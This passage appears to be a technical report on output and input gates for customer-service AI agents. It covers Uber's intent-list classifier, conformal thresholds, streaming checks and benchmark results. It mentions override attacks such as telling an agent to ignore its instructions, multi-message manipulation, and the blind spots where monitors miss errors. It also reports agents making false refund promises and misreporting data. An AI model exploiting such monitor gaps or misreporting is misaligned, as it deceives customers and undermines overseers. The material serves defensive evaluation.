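Uber's Persona Guardrail, which Pal and colleagues described in October 2026, mainly checks whether a message falls within the agent's job. Each agent has two lists of intents for customers' requests, one permitted and one prohibited, and two more for its own replies. An intent is a short description of a kind of message. The retailer's permitted replies might include "explains whether an order qualifies for a refund".

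A language model drafts the permitted lists from the agent's code, instructions and tools. Uber then compares the draft with real traffic and adds legitimate requests that the draft left out. The prohibited lists cover known attacks, such as telling the agent to ignore its instructions, and can include harmless topics outside the agent's job. Uber keeps one central list of attacks for all its agents, so an attack discovered on one agent can be blocked on the others. It also removes overlaps between permitted and prohibited intents, because they make the classifier less certain.

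One language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, acts as the classifier for both gates and every agent. It receives the lists and a single message, and answers only "allow" or "block". Pal and colleagues considered three other designs:

- Similarity search was the fastest, but it coped poorly with new kinds of request and needed up-to-date examples for every agent.
- A classifier trained on particular agents did well on those agents but worse on others, and needed retraining when an agent's job changed.
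- A combination of similarity search and a language model was accurate, but Uber would have had to maintain both systems.

With the chosen design, Uber can change an agent's remit by editing a list.

Choosing a model meant balancing approval of legitimate requests, rejection of attacks, and speed. In tests on one of Uber's agents, Qwen3-30B-A3B approved 99 to 100% of legitimate requests, but also 15% of a general set of attacks. The smaller Qwen3-8B approved 7% of the attacks, but only 85 to 93% of the legitimate requests. Qwen3-VL-30B approved 7% of the attacks and 96 to 99% of the legitimate requests, but was too slow for Uber's delay target.

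If the retailer used this design, the headphones reply would match the permitted intent about refunds and pass. The classifier receives neither the returns article nor the order, so it can't detect that the reply is false. The retailer could prohibit "offers refunds more than 30 days after delivery", and the gate might then catch the sentence about 60 days. But if the agent had written only "Yes, you can still return them for a full refund", the gate would need the delivery date to identify the error. The goodwill promise would be easier to stop, because the retailer could prohibit exceptions to its refund policy.

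### What Uber's benchmark shows

Pal and colleagues tested the classifier with different instructions on their benchmark of 2,180 messages. The table below shows the main results, which cover 2,000 of these. The false-approval rate is the share of malicious or out-of-scope messages that the classifier let through.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy | False-approval rate | False-block rate | Out-of-scope messages caught |
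|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| First permitted list | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 83.3% |
| Refined permitted list | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 93.5% |
| Prohibited list only | 71.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Refined permitted list and prohibited list | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% | 96.8% |

Pal and colleagues refined the permitted list by reading the classifier's mistakes and rewording the intents. They also refined a list on one half of the benchmark and tested it on the other, where accuracy was 96.0%, so the improvement wasn't limited to the messages they had studied. However, both halves came from the same sources and templates, and real customers may be less predictable.

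Adding the prohibited list reduced false approvals from 47 to 20 but raised false blocks from 36 to 82. Pal and colleagues prefer the permitted list alone because it is more accurate overall. Overall accuracy treats both errors as equally bad, but a company might accept the extra blocks if the messages the prohibited list stops could do serious harm. There would be more of these extra blocks in ordinary traffic, which contains a much larger share of acceptable messages than the benchmark does. Uber's live policies include prohibited intents, so Uber does not run exactly the setup that was most accurate on the benchmark.

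The results also combine the two gates. Of the 2,180 messages, 1,384 are customers' requests and 796 are agents' replies. Pal and colleagues don't report accuracy for the replies alone, so the output gate's accuracy could be higher or lower than the overall figures.

The other 180 messages combine a legitimate request with a malicious or out-of-scope one, and the classifier blocked 92.2% of them. Blocking them helps against attacks hidden in ordinary requests, but a customer who asked about a refund and also wanted a poem about headphones would probably get no answer to either request.

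### Shadow mode and limited enforcement

To change a live list, someone at Uber always edits a copy and tests it on clear-cut cases, on attacks and difficult cases, and on a sample of real traffic. These tests exclude the examples that prompted the change. The new version must also pass a human review.

The new version then runs in shadow mode, judging a sample of live traffic while the old version still decides what customers see. Uber studies the cases where the two versions disagree. If the results are good, the new version starts making real decisions in a limited rollout before taking over completely. If it fails at any point, Uber keeps or restores the old version.

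Shadow mode is good at revealing false blocks. The retailer could read every reply that a new gate would have stopped, before the gate blocked any real replies. Misses are harder to find because they are scattered among the tens of thousands of replies the gate allows each day.

Uber has a stronger model judge a sample of messages without seeing the gate's decisions, because comparing two versions of the gate can miss a bad reply that both allow. People then review the cases where the model and the gate disagree, along with some where they agree.

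Shadow mode also can't show how customers react to a blocked reply. They might rephrase the question, ask for a human or give up, and the retailer will find out only when the gate starts blocking real replies.

### Uber's production results and their limits

Pal and colleagues report production error rates of under 1% for false blocks and under 2% for false approvals, but they don't say how many messages these rates are based on. Both rates are lower than in the benchmark, which is plausible because the benchmark contains many deliberately difficult cases.

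The 2% figure is weak evidence of how often the gate approves false promises. In production, Pal and colleagues count a false approval only when the gate allows a malicious or out-of-scope message. The headphones reply is neither, so approving it would not count as an error.

The gate was also tested against language models acting as attackers. Some had the exact list of permitted intents, and the gate still blocked over 85% of the attacks written by the most capable one. The models often refused to write attacks, so a determined person might do better.

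Pal and colleagues say their results do not show that the gate protects against attacks spread over several messages. The gate judges each message separately, so a customer could first persuade the agent that "the standard option" means a refund without a return, and later ask for the standard option. Each message might look acceptable on its own. The results also do not cover unauthorised tool actions or attacks hidden in the documents an agent reads. Uber plans to add checks on whole conversations and on tool calls.

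### Gates that read the agent's steps

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a gate that, like Uber's output gate, runs just before the reply is sent, but reads everything the agent did, including its tool calls. In the headphones example, if the agent had looked up the order, such a gate could compare the promise with the delivery date. If the agent hadn't, the gate could detect the missing step.

A judge given the agent's steps may still miss the promise. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) built a simulated refund desk and created 300 faulty runs, each by making one change to a correct run. In 200 of them the final reply stayed the same, for example when the agent skipped the eligibility check before issuing a refund. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these, depending on the fault. But it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it wasn't detecting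 the faults.

When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 and wrongly flagged none of 100 correct runs. In another 50 runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise to the reply, and the model caught only 9. The model was fairly small, with 14 billion parameters, so a stronger one might do better. A company that gives its gate the agent's steps should test separately whether the gate catches false promises in the reply.

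## How often gates miss harmful replies and block good ones

Suppose the retailer's output gate has a miss rate of 5%, rather than the 2% assumed earlier, and still has a false-block rate of 1%. In a month it stops 950 harmful replies, lets 50 through and, as before, stops 9,990 acceptable ones. Only 950 of its 10,940 blocks are correct, or about 9%. In general,

**share of blocks that are correct = b × (1 − m) / (b × (1 − m) + (1 − b) × f)**

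where b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate. The table changes one of these at a time.

| Case | Harmful replies stopped | Good replies stopped | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate above | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Miss rate falls to 0% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| False-block rate falls to 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| Base rate rises to 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
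| Base rate rises to 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

Even if the gate caught every harmful reply, the share of its blocks that are wrong would barely change. The last row resembles a benchmark in which half the examples are harmful. The same gate can be wrong in 1% of its blocks on such a test and in 91% of them at the shop.

The gate wrongly stops about 10.5 good replies for each harmful one it catches, so it is still worth having if the average harmful reply does more than 10.5 times as much damage as a wrong block. Dangerous advice easily does that much damage, but a mistake about opening hours may not, especially if every block sends the customer to a queue for a human employee.

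### Moving the threshold

Many gates score each reply on how suspicious it looks and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold blocks fewer good replies but lets more harmful ones through. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on about 8,000 emails, half of them spam or phishing. It compared two ways of choosing a threshold for three models, aiming to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails.

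| Model | Threshold | Bad emails caught | Legitimate emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Lower | 93.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Higher | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | Lower | 88.7% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | Higher | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| BERT, trained on similar emails | Lower | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| BERT, trained on similar emails | Higher | 99.5% | 0.6% |

The Claude figures are for emails, not agent replies, but they show how the trade-off could look at the retailer. With the higher threshold, the gate would miss 63 more harmful replies a month than with the lower one, but block about 32,000 fewer good ones. The lower threshold would make sense only if missing a harmful reply were more than about 500 times as bad as blocking a good one.

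GPT-4o's catch rate fell so far because its scores were coarse. It used only 10 different values and Claude used 11, while BERT, a much smaller model, used 1,176. With so few values, the next available threshold can be much too strict or much too lax. Bista and colleagues got finer scores by running GPT-4o three times with some randomness and averaging the results, which triples the number of model calls. At the 1% target, the averaged scores caught 73.2% of bad emails, compared with 28.5% for a single random run, and both flagged about 0.5% of legitimate ones.

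### Conformal risk control

A company can choose a threshold by trying several on labelled examples, but the one that looks best may partly owe its result to luck. Conformal risk control is a method that allows for this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the setting that blocks least while satisfying

**(n / (n + 1)) × R + B / (n + 1) ≤ α**

where n is the number of labelled examples, R the average loss on them at that setting, B the largest possible loss and α the target. To control misses, the retailer uses only harmful replies as examples. The loss is 1 if the gate misses a reply and 0 if it catches it, so B is 1 and the condition becomes

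**(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α**

The extra 1 stands for the next harmful reply, which the method counts as a miss. If the retailer has 199 labelled harmful replies and wants a miss rate of at most 5%, it can raise the threshold until the gate misses nine of them, since (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) is 5%. With fewer than 19 labelled harmful replies, no threshold meets the target even if the gate misses none, so the method blocks every reply.

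The guarantee comes from ranking the 199 scores together with the score of the next harmful reply. If that reply is equally likely to land in any of the 200 positions, it has a 10 in 200 chance of being among the ten lowest, where the gate would miss it.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, explains that the 5% is an average over the random choice of labelled examples as well as the new case. The true miss rate of the retailer's threshold therefore depends on which examples were drawn. With 199 examples, it will usually be between 2.4% and 8.4%, and it will exceed 5% almost half the time. If the retailer wants to be 95% sure that its own threshold meets the target, the gate can miss only four of the 199 examples, which means blocking more good replies.

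An LLM judge that answers only "block" or "allow" has no threshold to adjust. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, adjust the judge's instructions instead. They generate many versions, test each on held-out attacks, and keep those whose upper bound on the miss rate is below the target. They then choose the one that blocks the fewest harmless messages.

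Trying many versions of the instructions makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so each has to meet a stricter standard. To show with 95% confidence that a single version misses at most 5% of attacks, the retailer would need to test it on 59 attacks with no misses. If it tried 20 versions, it would need 117 attacks, again with no misses. Jawad and colleagues chose instructions this way on four datasets of attacks and data leaks, and the chosen instructions stayed within the target on new examples. They did not test the method on false statements.

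### When the guarantee fails

All these guarantees assume that the labelled examples resemble live traffic. Conformal risk control requires the examples and the next case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If the retailer calibrates only on harmful replies, a change in how often they occur does not by itself break the guarantee. But if a tenth of harmful replies are now about a new gift-card scheme, and the gate misses all of those and still misses 5% of the rest, its overall miss rate rises from 5% to 14.5%.

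The retailer will also struggle to collect suitable examples. It would have to read about 199,000 randomly chosen replies to find 199 harmful ones. Harmful replies that it wrote itself or took from old complaints would not be a random sample of what the agent gets wrong now. Acceptable replies are much easier to find, so the retailer could calibrate on those and guarantee a false-block rate instead. Bista and colleagues set their higher thresholds this way, using 2,000 legitimate emails. This method gives no guarantee about how many harmful replies get through.

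Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested how well thresholds set on one dataset worked on another, for tasks such as answering questions. The share of errors among the released answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. These were hard cases because the models' error rates were above the target before any filtering. Updating the threshold as new labels arrived did not help in these transfers, but it cut violations from 60% to 4% in a test where the data changed gradually.

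Kotte also calculates how much even a perfect gate must withhold:

**minimum share withheld = (error rate without the gate − target) / (1 − target)**

Mistral Large 3 reported its data unfaithfully in 55% of the airline runs that Cao and colleagues graded. A gate would have to withhold at least half of all runs to bring that rate down to 10% among the runs it released. Improving an agent this unreliable would help more than improving its gate.

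A weak score also makes a guaranteed limit on missed bad answers useless in practice. Sinha used a conformal method to set the thresholds for the similarity checks described earlier. On the hardest dataset, the checks flagged 90% of good answers even when the target allowed 20% misses instead of 5%. The calibration worked, but the scores barely separated good answers from bad ones.

A gate can also meet one overall target while missing a large share of the most damaging replies. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate threshold and target for each kind of field in an agent's tool calls. The retailer could do the same for each type of harmful reply, but it would need at least 19 examples of each type to set a 5% target.

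### Tests on abusive and dangerous content

Uber and DoorDash measured gates they had built themselves. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* is an outside comparison of three unnamed cloud platforms as they stood before March 10, 2025. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection for AI systems.

Unit 42 gave all three the same underlying model and set every safety filter to its strictest level. It then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones that had worked against language models in earlier tests. When it switched off the input filters to test the output filters alone, the model refused 109 of the malicious prompts, which left only 14 for the output filters to stop.

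| Result | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts stopped by the input filter, of 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Malicious prompts stopped by the input filter, of 123 | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Remaining cases stopped by the output filter, of 14 | 9 | 13 | 8 |

Platform 3's input filter caught only two more malicious prompts than Platform 2's, but it blocked over 20 times as many harmless ones. Most of the harmless prompts it blocked were maths questions, so a shop would probably see a different rate of wrongly blocked prompts.

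The output filters blocked almost no harmless replies. Even so, a filter that blocks none of 1,000 harmless replies in a test could have a false-block rate of up to 0.3% by the rule of three. At the retailer, that would be up to 3,000 replies a month.

Fourteen cases are too few to rank the output filters. The 95% interval for Platform 3's catch rate runs from about 33% to 79%. Unit 42's figures also conflict in places. Another of its tables lists 2, 1 and 0 catches for the output filters, but the higher numbers match its count of harmful replies that got through.

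*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tests whether reviewing replies works better than filtering prompts. The filter, Jev, returns the probability that a text is harmful. It guarded a small language model that received 720 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones written to sound dangerous. In a tiered version, Jev blocked prompts scoring at least 0.9 and let through those below 0.3. For prompts in between, the model wrote a reply and Jev checked it.

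| Set-up | Unsafe prompts answered, of 720 | Harmless prompts refused, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 | 3 |
| Input filter, threshold 0.5 | 17 | 27 |
| Tiered filter without reply review | 47 | 4 |
| Tiered filter with reply review | 40 | 10 |

Reply review blocked seven more answers to unsafe prompts and six more to harmless ones, including one about judo. A person who read these 13 replies judged seven harmful and six safe. Nearly half of the 79 reviewed replies answered unsafe prompts. In ordinary traffic, far fewer prompts are unsafe, so a much smaller share of blocks would be correct.

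When Cognetti and Krishnamachari adjusted both designs to refuse the same share of harmless prompts, the tiered design did slightly better, but its advantage was not consistent on new prompts. The count of answered unsafe prompts also overstates the harm, because six of 40 sampled answers that the unfiltered model gave to such prompts were safe.

Jev reviewed each reply without seeing the customer's question, which may have contributed to its mistakes. Anthropic has tested a classifier that reads both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red teamers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against this classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 against an older system that judged questions and replies separately. That is about half the rate, but with so few weaknesses the difference could be due to chance. Determined attackers lower catch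 rates, so a gate will probably do better on a fixed set of prompts than against such attackers.

### What Anthropic reports from live traffic

Anthropic's classifiers mainly guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would not detect a false refund promise, but their results show how low the rate of false blocks can be in real conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first practical version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. That is about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

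Cunningham and colleagues reduced both figures. They first built a two-stage system in which a small classifier reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The small classifier's false alarms are tolerable because it doesn't block anything itself. This change, along with newer models and more efficient software, made the system 5.4 times cheaper to run than a single large classifier.

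They then replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model already produces while writing its reply. The new system used about one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier. In shadow mode on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. At that rate, it would block 500 of the retailer's million monthly replies, compared with 3,800 at the earlier rate of 0.38%.

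The false-block rate is unlikely to be higher than 0.05%, because some of the flags may have been correct. The flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful replies the system missed. The design that uses the least compute requires access to the model's internal numbers. A retailer renting a model usually lacks that access, though the provider could run the probe.

### Tests on false statements

Models are much worse at catching false statements. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, built a benchmark called HaluCheck by inserting errors into accurate texts and into records of agents at work. They tested 14 models on it, giving half a point whenever a model said it was uncertain.

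Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on texts about real people, places and events, at about 84%. Most other models scored between 50% and 70%, and guessing would give about 50%. On the agents' records, the best score was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese.

The agent records are closer to what a support gate checks. The inserted errors include planning based on information the agent was never given and misreading a tool's output. The models had to compare each step with the rest of the record and could not rely on general knowledge.

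If a gate with 72% accuracy made both kinds of error at the same rate, it would miss 28% of harmful replies and block 28% of good ones. At the retailer, it would stop 720 harmful replies and about 280,000 good ones. A higher threshold would block fewer good replies but miss more harmful ones. Language models were asked to write the errors in HaluCheck, so a real agent's mistakes could be easier or harder to spot.

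*SIRIN* (2026) reports tests on RAGTruth, a set of answers that language models wrote from source documents, containing naturally occurring errors. The table shows how often a detector rates an ungrounded answer as more suspicious than a grounded one (guessing would give 50%).

| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Descriptions of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained on this task | 93.5% | 91.8% | 93.4% |
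| GPT-5.4-mini, untrained | 88.8% | 82.0% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 76.1% | 64.2% | 79.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 81.6% | 63.0% | 49.0% |

After training on examples from a benchmark, a small model beat a stronger one on the same benchmark. This is encouraging for a company that can label its own replies, but Qiu and colleagues found that training helped models recognise particular patterns of error and did not carry over reliably to different data.

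DeBERTa's result on descriptions of data also shows that F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall, can be misleading. DeBERTa's F1 score was 78.3% even though it ranked answers no better than chance. Flagging every answer would produce the same score if about 64% of the answers were ungrounded, but a score of only 0.2% if 1 in 1,000 were.

LLM judges often raise few false alarms but miss many wrong answers. In *KG-Guard* (2026), which tests answers drawn from a database of facts, 85.3% of the answers that GPT-5-mini flagged were wrong, but it caught only 45.3% of all the wrong answers. A detector built for the task caught 81.3% of them with almost the same precision.

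Results were worse for a mental health chatbot in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), where GPT judges missed 90.7% of the hallucinations in one dataset and 98.4% in another. The study attributes this to a lack of guidance about the subject, so a company can't assume that a judge that works on refund policies will also work on health advice.

Some systems remove or rewrite unsupported claims so that the customer still gets an answer. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. Removing claims reduced hallucinations the most, but the repairs also changed 83.5% of the answers that the benchmark labels as clean. As with blocking, a system can improve its hallucination score just by deleting more.

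The labels in these benchmarks can be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reviewed cases where a model disagreed with the benchmark, and sometimes agreed with the model. Some detector results counted as errors may therefore be correct, but wrong labels are unlikely to explain miss rates above 90%.

### When the agent and the gate make the same mistake

A gate can miss a much larger share of the agent's real errors than of errors invented to test it. Suppose 300 of the retailer's 1,000 harmful replies repeat an outdated help article that still lists a 60-day return window. A gate that checks replies against the same article will pass all 300. If it also misses 5% of the other 700, it lets through 335 of the 1,000, a miss rate of 33.5%.

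Sharing a model can have a similar effect. The multiple-choice study by Kim and colleagues found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured how much judges' errors overlapped when they graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts, using human labels as the reference. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

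This limits the value of adding a second gate. If the retailer's first gate misses 50 harmful replies, a second gate with an independent 5% miss rate would let only two or three of them through, but one that repeats 96% of the first gate's misses would let 48 through. In the grading study, sending Jev's uncertain cases to an LLM judge raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen after seeing the answers. The 96% figure comes from comparing two judges on only Jev's most confident errors, so the overlap between an agent and its gate could be larger or smaller.

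Even a strong gate can miss errors if it lacks the information to check for them. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), nearly all the models tested detected more than 80% of the nonexistent court cases. None could reliably detect wrong page numbers, because many page numbers appear only in paid legal databases that the models could not open. Similarly, a gate without the delivery date cannot reliably check a reply about whether an item can still be returned.

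The retailer can look for this overlap by inserting errors into some replies and checking whether the gate misses the agent's own errors more often than the inserted ones. If it misses them much more often, sorting the agent's errors by cause may show whether they come from an old article, a missing record or the model itself.

Giving the gate its own copy of the facts keeps it from repeating some of the agent's errors. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this for agents that change computer systems. A record can change after the agent reads it, so a gate can compare the version number the agent read with the current one before allowing an action. When the gate relied on the agent to supply the number it had read, it allowed unsafe changes in 4.9% of decisions, because the agent sometimes gave a wrong number that happened to match the updated record.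 When the surrounding software supplied the number it saved when the agent read the record, the gate allowed no unsafe changes.

That gate also blocked 80% of actions after harmless changes, because any edit to a record changed its version number. A third gate checked the facts that made the action safe. The retailer's gate could similarly look up the delivery date just before the agent issues a refund. The third gate blocked no actions after harmless changes and allowed none after unsafe changes that its rules covered. Zheng and colleagues then tried five hazards that the rules did not mention, and the gate allowed all five.

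## Delay, streaming and what happens when a gate fails

A gate has to finish its check before it releases a reply, so every customer waits, including the 999 in 1,000 whose replies are fine. If the retailer's check takes one second, its customers spend about 278 hours a month waiting, and only 17 minutes of that is for harmful replies.

### How engineers shorten the check

A language model reads its input, then writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The writing is often the slow part. At 80 tokens a second, an LLM judge that explains its verdict in 100 tokens takes 1.25 seconds to write it, while a judge that writes a single token takes about a hundredth of a second. Uber's gate answers with one token, "allow" or "block", but this gives the agent no explanation to help it write a better draft.

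The gate's input also includes its instructions on every call. Pal and colleagues report that the instructions and policy make up about 93% of the input text. Because this part comes first and stays the same, the server can process it once and reuse the stored result, then process only the new message on each call.

A model can also be large without being slow. Uber's model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. In the tests Uber used to choose a model, this model took a median of 95 milliseconds (ms), while an 8-billion-parameter model took 170 ms. A 3-billion-parameter model was faster, at 81 ms, but it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests.

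Running a fast check first, as DoorDash does, mainly reduces the average delay. Suppose a similarity check takes 10 ms and sends a fifth of replies to a judge that takes one second. The average delay is 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 210 ms, but one customer in five still waits just over a second.

### Uber's measurements

Uber wanted at least 90% of calls to the gate's model to finish in under 100 ms, a target it set as a fixed fraction of the whole application's response time. Pal and colleagues tested the model on a single accelerator, a chip built for this kind of computing, at 5 to 50 requests a second. The median call took 19 to 25 ms, and 90% of calls finished within 57 to 61 ms.

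The slowest calls were more sensitive to load. The 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of calls finish, was 77 ms at 5 requests a second, passed 100 ms at 30, and reached 104 ms at 50. The retailer sends only about 0.4 replies a second on average, so one accelerator could run both an input gate and an output gate with plenty of spare capacity. But the retailer would have to pay for an accelerator that sits idle most of the time, and probably for a second one in case the first fails.

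These times exclude the network and the rest of the application. They are also much shorter than the same model's 95 ms median in the selection tests. A newer serving system cut the delay by about 30%, which is too little to explain the gap, so the selection tests may have included overhead that the load test left out. Customers probably wait longer than the load test suggests.

Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not consistently meet the target because each request had to travel to an outside server and wait for a response. Running its own model let Uber choose where to run it, what to cache and which hardware to use.

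A retailer that rents its models may not need to be this fast. GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, so a half-second check would account for only about 5% of the wait. But GDS found that users were more satisfied when it simulated faster answers.

### Streaming a reply

Many chat services stream their replies, showing the text while the model is still writing it. An agent that writes 40 tokens a second takes four seconds to finish a 160-token reply, but with streaming the customer can start reading almost immediately. A gate that needs the finished reply removes this advantage, even if the check is very fast. For this reason, GDS would have to redesign some of GOV.UK Chat's safeguards before it could stream answers.

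One compromise is to split the reply into chunks and release each chunk once it passes. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *SentGuard* with replies of 160 tokens, chunks of about 10 tokens and checks of 36 ms. The table applies their figures to an agent that writes 40 tokens a second.

| Method | First text appears | Reply is complete | What the customer may see before a block |
|---|---|---|---|
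| Hold the whole reply | 4.04 s | 4.04 s | Nothing |
| Pause the agent to check each chunk | 0.29 s | 4.58 s | Earlier chunks that passed |
| Check each chunk while the agent writes the next | 0.29 s | 4.04 s | Earlier chunks that passed |
| Show text at once and check it in the background | 0.03 s | 4.00 s | The harmful text itself |

Checking one chunk while the agent writes the next hides almost all the delay, if a chunk takes longer to write than to check. In the simulation, the added delay was 36 ms at speeds up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, chunks took longer to check than to write, and the added delay rose to 102.5 ms.

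A slower judge therefore needs longer chunks:

**tokens per chunk ≥ tokens written per second × seconds per check**

If the retailer rents a judge that takes half a second, its chunks should be at least 40 × 0.5 = 20 tokens long. The first text would then appear after one second and the reply would be complete after 4.5 seconds.

### What Amazon's and Microsoft's customers may see

Amazon's Bedrock service offers both chunked and background checks. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default synchronous mode holds one or more chunks until the scan is done. In asynchronous mode, the customer receives each chunk immediately and may see inappropriate text before the scan detects it and the service blocks the rest. Asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information, such as card numbers.

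Even the safer mode can release a false statement too early. Bedrock's agents check their output every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). In the headphones reply from earlier, the first sentence, "Yes, you can still return them for a full refund", is almost exactly 50 characters long. Without the delivery date, a gate has no basis for blocking it. The next sentence gives the returns period as 60 days, which contradicts the retailer's article. By the time the gate checks that sentence, the customer has already seen the promise of a refund. A gate that held the whole reply could have stopped both sentences.

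Microsoft's Azure service has a similar pair of modes. By default it checks each chunk before showing it. With its Asynchronous Filter, text appears immediately, and Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees a warning only within about 1,000 characters of the violation. The headphones reply is 95 characters long, so the customer could read all of it before the warning arrived. In Microsoft's example, the service has already sent nearly 1,000 characters when the filter stops the model partway through song lyrics.

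Microsoft advises developers who use the asynchronous mode to remove the offending text from the screen. That helps if the customer hasn't read it yet, but a customer who has already read a refund promise will still remember it. Microsoft recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools.

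Developers may still switch to the asynchronous mode just to make the text look smoother. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page about text that arrives slowly and in big chunks, repeats users' advice to turn on the Asynchronous Filter. The retailer could instead keep the default and display each approved chunk gradually.

### Detectors that judge unfinished replies

Most safety classifiers are trained on complete replies and do worse on partial ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured the difference with a 7-billion-parameter model. It wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless replies when it checked them whole, and 37% when it checked the same replies token by token as they grew.

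Each new check is another chance to raise a false alarm. If a gate checks a reply 16 times, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will stop about 15% of good replies (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Real checks of the same reply are not independent, so the true figure is usually lower.

Li and colleagues trained a detector for partial replies. It scores each token as the agent writes it and stops the reply once it has counted a set number of harmful tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version missed 2.8% of harmful replies and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. On average it needed the first 18% of a harmful reply to decide, and it caught over 80% of harmful replies within the first 30%.

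The company can adjust how many harmful tokens it takes to stop a reply. As Li and colleagues raised this number, the share of harmful replies caught fell from about 99% to 91%, and the share of stopped replies that were harmless fell from about 16% to 2%. They suggest that customer service might accept missing more harmful replies to avoid annoying customers with false alarms. This is sensible when the missed replies are mildly rude, but not when they contain dangerous advice.

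Their test was probably easier than live traffic. They kept only replies whose overall label was consistent with the labels for their sentences. This removed about a third of the original collection, probably including many of the ambiguous cases. About 44% of the remaining replies were harmful. At the retailer, a false-block rate of 2.3% would cut off about 23,000 good replies a month, some after the customer had already read half the reply.

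Yu and colleagues' detector, SentGuard, checks a reply at the end of each sentence, so it has more context than a token-by-token detector. Across five benchmarks, it flagged 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences. It also flagged 7.4% of safe replies at some point, ranging from 4.5% to 15.2% across benchmarks. On one benchmark, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 24.6% of safe replies, compared with 7.9% for SentGuard, and caught fewer unsafe replies within the first two sentences.

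At 7.4%, the retailer would cut off about 74,000 good replies a month. An ordinary shop would probably cut off fewer, because these benchmarks concentrate on sensitive subjects, and *FreoStream* (2026) notes that streaming detectors often block sensitive but harmless text. The 90.5% figure also doesn't measure how much harmful text reached the reader. Yu and colleagues count sentences from the start of the reply. If the first sentence is harmful and the detector reacts only to the second, the reply counts as caught within two sentences, even though the reader has already seen the first.

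*Kelp* (2025) describes several streaming detectors that, like Anthropic's probe, reuse the model's internal numbers. A company that rents its model therefore usually can't run them itself.

Li et al. and Yu et al. tested their detectors on abusive and dangerous content, where a few words can reveal the problem. False promises are harder to judge early. If the agent starts to write "You can return them for a full refund if they arrived in the last 30 days", a detector that stops it after "refund" blocks a correct answer. For replies about refunds or warranties, the retailer should hold the whole reply until the gate has checked it. Most such replies are short, so this adds a few seconds at most.

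### Voice agents

There is much less evidence about voice agents. Yu and colleagues tested only text, and they expect audio to be harder because harmful content can unfold in continuous sound without clear sentence boundaries. Filters built for text may not cover audio. For example, Azure's standard filtering does not apply to prompts and replies that audio models such as Whisper process, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*.

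Checking in the background is riskier on the phone, because a company can't take back spoken words the way it can delete text from a screen. But if the agent writes text and a second system reads it aloud, the company can check the text first. At 40 tokens a second, the agent would write the whole headphones reply in about half a second, while saying the first sentence takes about four seconds. The retailer could therefore hold a short reply like this until the check is complete, with only a brief silence. If an agent produces speech directly, the company can't check the words first unless the agent also produces a transcript ahead of the sound.

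### Fail open and fail closed

Sometimes a check crashes or takes too long. The gate fails open if the company's software then sends replies unchecked, and fails closed if it sends none.

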